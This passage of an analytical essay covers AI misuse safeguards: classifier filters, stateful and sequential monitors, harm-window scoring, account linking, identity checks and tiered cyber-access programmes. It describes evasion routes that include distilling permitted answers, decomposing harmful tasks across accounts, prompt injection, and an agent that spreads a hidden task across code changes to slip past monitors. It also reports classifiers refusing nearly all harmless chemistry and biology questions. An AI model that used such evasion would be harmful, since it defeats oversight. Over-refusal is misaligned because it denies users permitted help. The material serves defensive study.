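All these tests measure whether attackers can get forbidden answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested the guarded demonstration system against an attacker who needs only permitted answers and uses them to train another model. The system refused 99.92% of the researchers' harmless questions about making ordinary chemicals. It even refused to name the easiest and safest chemical to make.

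The researchers nevertheless collected 4,035 answers that the system permitted and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. This closed 49.0% of the gap between Llama and a leading model on the chemical-weapons tasks, compared with 47.2% when they trained it on an unguarded model's answers to harmless chemistry questions. The filter had blocked almost everything an honest chemist might ask on the subject without visibly reducing Llama's gains.

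The two sets of questions were different, so the small gap between 49.0% and 47.2% means little. Both sets of answers were also harmless, so the comparison leaves out the filter's benefit of blocking openly harmful answers. In a separate experiment, training on openly harmful answers produced a gain about 50% larger than training on harmless ones. Kaunismaa and colleagues' conclusion that the classifiers provide "essentially no protection" in some subjects is therefore fair for training on harmless answers, but not for the filter as a whole.

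Anthropic faced a similar trade-off with Fable 5. The company judged that the model could give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon, so it launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. When the classifier detects a biology request, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but anyone who wanted to use Fable 5 for biology got little benefit from it.

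In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model on biology requests. Users can now ask about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement gives no figure for how many it misses.

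Some of the original interruptions were therefore avoidable, because a better classifier can distinguish a question about a blood test from a request for help with a weapon. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users will also see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity. Providers also have a commercial reason to make such improvements. The founder of a company that directs requests to different models told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions.

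Better classifiers help much less with dual-use requests, where the same answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Making a live vaccine requires growing the disease-causing organism. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. The company plans to give trusted researchers separate access, which requires knowing who the user is as well as what they ask.

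## What do defences that look beyond the single prompt achieve?

A stateful monitor assesses a user's requests together, so it can detect a harmful purpose that no single request reveals. In tests, such monitors catch more misuse than prompt-level defences, but they also flag many innocent people. They work only if the provider can tell which requests belong together.

### Keeping a user's most suspicious requests

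The simplest way to let a monitor consider more than one prompt is to show it a user's latest requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, who built the biology questions for measuring uplift, tried this with fewer than 100 requests at a time. It worked well when about half of a malicious user's requests were harmful. It failed when harmless requests greatly outnumbered the harmful ones, because the older evidence was no longer among the requests shown to the monitor.

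They therefore built a monitor that keeps the most suspicious requests instead of the latest ones:

1. A version of the Llama Guard 3 filter, which they had trained on similar attacks, scores each request for harm.
2. The monitor stores the 30 highest-scoring requests from each user's history, however old they are.
3. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the stored requests, starting with the most suspicious, and decides whether the user is malicious.
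4. If it decides that the user is malicious, the provider refuses that user's later requests.

The researchers simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for stored histories. With the much smaller Llama Guard 3, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. A history seems to help mainly when the judge is capable enough to connect the requests in it. The method adds fairly little computation, at one model call per request.

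Even at an AUC of 0.86, a monitor that flagged 1% of innocent users would catch only about 21% of malicious users, compared with about 6% at an AUC of 0.71, on the same bell-curve assumption as for prompt filters. Harmless requests in a malicious user's history could still raise false positives significantly for every classifier in the test. As in the single-prompt test, though, ordinary traffic should be easier to tell apart from malicious traffic.

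### Following a conversation as it develops

Other monitors follow a whole conversation or agent task. Chen and colleagues (2025) developed *sequential monitors*, which judge the series of requests so far each time a new one arrives. To test these monitors, they split harmful agent tasks into harmless-looking steps and had people check the results. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), who reused the data in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, report that Chen and colleagues found that unrelated harmless steps in between made the harm harder to recognise.

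Research on models' internal states gives one reason to expect defences to work better when they look at more than one prompt. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that harmful content becomes easier to distinguish from harmless content in a model's internal states as a conversation goes on. It also reports that models often represent harmfulness in these conversations differently from harmfulness in single prompts, so a probe built from single prompts may miss it.

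Giving a monitor more history is not enough by itself. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over many changes to a program. Monitors that only received more of the history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it. Averaging risk scores over a conversation doesn't work well either. If nine messages score 0.1 and one scores 0.9, the average is 0.18, which looks harmless.

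Designers also disagree about when a monitor should step in. TurnGate, described in *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), reads the conversation history and the model's proposed answer, and blocks the first answer that would enable harm. The monitor in *THRD* (2026) evaluates each answer only after the user has received it and uses the result at the next turn, on the reasoning that one partly helpful answer rarely completes a harmful task. That may be true early in a conversation, but if an answer supplies the last missing piece, the user already has it by the time the monitor responds.

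### The harm window

Most tests of monitors count a flag as a success wherever it comes in the conversation. Pramod and colleagues also measured whether the flag came at the right time. Their benchmark has about 6,200 agent transcripts. Some contain decomposed tasks and others contain *prompt injections*, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as an email.

The *harm window* starts when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript, the agent drafts an email designed to steal passwords at message 14, but the window starts at message 25, when it commits to sending the email. The agent then collects the passwords and logs in, and the window ends at message 68, when it sends the stolen data to the attacker. Flagging the agent at message 1 would interrupt it before it had done anything wrong,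 and waiting until message 71 would be too late to stop the theft.

Written as a formula, the aim is to maximise

P(first flag falls in the harm window | harmful task), while keeping P(any flag | harmless task) ≤ 0.1.

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows four of them, all using the same 26-billion-parameter model.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC, decomposed tasks | Decomposed tasks flagged at any point | First flag inside the harm window | AUC, prompt injections |
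|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
| The whole conversation, for the intent behind the tasks together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| The whole conversation, for harm in the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |
| Quotations that one model call selects and another scores | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 |

Chen and colleagues' monitors judge overall intent. This approach gave the best AUC on decomposed tasks but was little better than guessing on prompt injections, which makes sense because someone else can hijack an innocent user's agent. Judging the agent's actions worked on both.

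The best monitor put its first flag inside the window for only half of the decomposed tasks, and nearly all the others came too early. The researchers inspected 21 early flags and found that many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and that in one case nothing harmful had happened at all. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised success by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they checked. The 17% in the table is also partly due to the scoring, because that monitor often flagged the user's message just before the agent acted on it.

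An early flag can still stop an attack, so the low figures don't mean that the harm usually went unnoticed. But the provider would have to act on suspicion alone, and a reviewer might reasonably dismiss the flag.

The monitors also had trouble with transcripts in which the agent refused at the point where it would first have done something harmful. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because no harm followed. A provider looking for malicious users might want them anyway, since the request is some evidence about the user.

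These results may overstate performance in real use. The researchers chose the alarm thresholds for the harm-window scores on the same transcripts they used for the evaluation, and choosing them in advance lowered success on decomposed tasks by about 12 points on average. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all their tools. A model also labelled where harm began in the decomposed tasks, and a second model chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of a sample of 40 transcripts.

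### Most of the people flagged would be innocent

A false-positive limit of 10% is workable in a benchmark where harmful transcripts are common, but not in a service where malicious users are rare. Suppose 100 of a service's million users are malicious. A monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else will flag 90 malicious users and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged users will be malicious.

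The false-positive rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would flag only 10 more malicious people. The next table keeps detection at 90% and changes the false-positive rate.

| Innocent users wrongly flagged | Malicious users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Chance that a flagged user is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 99,990 | 0.09% |
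| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | About 100 | 47% |

A provider can improve on these odds by checking flagged users again. If a second check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, 81 malicious and about 100 innocent users would remain flagged. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because a toxicologist's questions are likely to look suspicious in both checks.

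The provider also has to decide how to respond to a flag. Closing 9,999 innocent accounts would be indefensible, but having another model review them more closely might delay those users only briefly.

### Connecting separate accounts

A monitor that keeps a history for each user fails if one person uses several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by grouping similar activity from different accounts. A standard monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then converts the request and its context into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and groups it with earlier requests that have similar embeddings.

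Usually nothing else happens. But if a request is suspicious by itself, or its group has collected enough suspicious activity, a language model reads the most suspicious entries together and decides whether to refuse. The trigger for a group depends partly on the sum of its highest scores, so several moderately suspicious requests can trigger a review that none would trigger alone.

The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns among harmless conversations, mostly with coding agents. With 10 harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 81% to 87% of the campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% at a similar rate of wrongful refusals. When the ratio rose to 100 to 1, detection fell to 65.8% for their monitor and 55% for the standard one, at a false-positive rate of 1.47%.

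The stateful monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier, with almost no extra delay for around 99% of requests. The improvement is useful but modest, and the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. In a real service, harmful conversations would probably be much rarer than one in 100.

The rate of wrongful refusals, 1.47%, is also high for everyday use. If mistakes were independent, a programmer would have a 77% chance of at least one wrongful refusal in 100 conversations. Anthropic's latest prompt-level classifiers refuse about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, although the two rates come from very different tests.

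Six testers with full access to the monitor's workings then spent two months attacking it, and the researchers used the results to improve it. The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variations of the same prompt across sessions and accounts, a pattern that a prompt-level defence cannot detect.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues conclude that their monitor helps with distributed misuse but doesn't solve it, because a determined attacker can still leave too little evidence for the monitor to group. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally that if a service can't tell who will combine the answers, no monitor can reliably stop decomposed tasks without refusing many innocent requests.

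### What a provider has to know and keep

All these monitors need records, because a provider that deletes each conversation as soon as it ends can't compare it with later ones. But many business customers don't want a supplier to keep their source code, legal documents or medical questions. Even storing only 30 requests per user is intrusive, because a monitor that selects the most suspicious ones is likely to pick out sensitive subjects. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor is a form of surveillance.

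Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives participants access to its models' more sensitive hacking abilities on the condition that the company retains data from all of them to watch for misuse. Organisations already exempt from data retention for certain models can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing to let eligible organisations store the data on cloud systems they control, which might reduce the loss of privacy while preserving the records.

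The records may also be with a cloud provider rather than the model's developer. Customers can use Anthropic's models through cloud services that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run. On Google's Agent Platform, customers who want access through the verification programme must switch on data sharing with Anthropic. This lets Anthropic see activity that it might otherwise miss, but it also gives a second company the customer's data.

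OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, include "safety context", which combines warning signs from different conversations (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message revealed the user's intent.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also widens its monitoring of accounts it considers higher-risk and has the model refuse a broader range of hacking requests from them. If OpenAI wrongly classes a user as higher-risk, a stricter model is a milder response than closing the account, but the user may not know why the model is less helpful.

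### Checking who the user is

Identity checks make it harder for one person to pose as many, and they give a provider a reason to trust some users with more access. They can also be intrusive. In June 2026, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it ask some users for a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that the change applies to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and lets them appeal.

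An appeal is better than an automatic ban. But if malicious users are as rare as in the example above, nearly everyone who hands over a passport to appeal will be innocent. Unlike a password, a face can't be replaced after a leak. Users have also criticised how long Persona, the company that carries out the checks, keeps their data.

Access controls can fail too. TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) reports at least five cases in which suspected malicious users got around Claude's regional access controls.

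Companies increasingly use identity checks to decide who gets sensitive capabilities at all. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, because finding a flaw in order to fix it takes the same skills as finding one to exploit. Since October 2026, vetted users have been able to apply for three levels of access with fewer blocks:

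| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins and confirming security flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to test their security | Organisations only, with up to 75 approved users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
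| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations only, with up to 25 approved users | None |

Applicants must prove their identity, and organisations must also confirm that they have certain security measures. Anthropic and the US government together review each application for Specialized Access. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, stay forbidden at every level.

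Vetting can help establish who has permission to test a system, which the wording of a request can't show. Anthropic can ask an organisation to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it still has to trust the answer.

The programme favours established organisations. An independent researcher can get only the lowest level, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without recognised credentials needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. People on Claude's free plan can't apply. Anthropic acknowledges that the model may still refuse work that an approved user's level allows. Researchers in poorer countries or at new companies may need the help most, but they may also have the most trouble meeting such conditions.

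OpenAI has a similar scheme. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported in August 2026 that the company had added two levels of access, Blue and Red, and a cybersecurity model for approved users only. When it released Astra, OpenAI first restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue.

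Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the limits will prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their systems. The company also says its checks may interrupt long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Attackers who use other models face no such delay, so restrictions on one company's model can leave defenders worse off for a time.

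Governments can also decide who gets access. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners approved by the US government. OpenAI agreed to this as a temporary step but said it should not become the long-term default. A government may know about threats that a company doesn't, but it could also favour some companies or countries for reasons unrelated to safety.

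Vetting controls who can make openly sensitive requests, but decomposed requests often don't look sensitive. Someone who needs only ordinary programming help can get it without applying. Identity checks would have to cover everyday use to prevent this, and Sun and colleagues note that stronger links between accounts and real people reduce both privacy and access.

### When the requests go to different companies

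Even with perfect records, a single company would miss someone who asks ChatGPT half the questions and Claude the other half. To detect this, the companies would have to share information about their users.

OpenAI describes much more limited cooperation. It is working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks. This could help companies agree on which attacks to fix first, which is useful because a technique that works on one model may work on another. But a shared rating contains no information about who asked what, so companies can't use it to detect that two harmless conversations at different companies belong to one harmful project.

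Sharing users' records would be more effective and much riskier. More people would have access to private conversations, and if companies exchanged lists of flagged accounts, each of the 9,999 innocent users in the example could lose access to several services at once. Companies could instead share only cases that a person had reviewed, but they would then miss the weak signals that stateful monitors are designed to collect.

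An attacker can do part of a task with an open-weight model on a private computer. Companies cannot see that part even if they share information with each other, so a monitor has to recognise the project from the remaining parts.

### Testing models in combination

A developer can still measure in advance how much its model adds to such a combination. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues did this with a set of difficult hacking exercises. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b solved none of them with a standard agent setup, but solved 36.7% to 40.0% when it directed GPT-5.2 agents that had not been told the overall goal. Neither a test of gpt-oss alone nor a test of GPT-5.2's refusals would have measured this ability.

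Developers would have to repeat such a test when a better open-weight model appears, because it may be better at dividing up the work.

The test should also include the monitor, because a combination that can finish a task in the laboratory is less dangerous if the provider usually stops it after a few steps. The number of harmful steps completed before detection is therefore more useful than a refusal rate, as long as the developer also reports how many innocent users the monitor interrupts.
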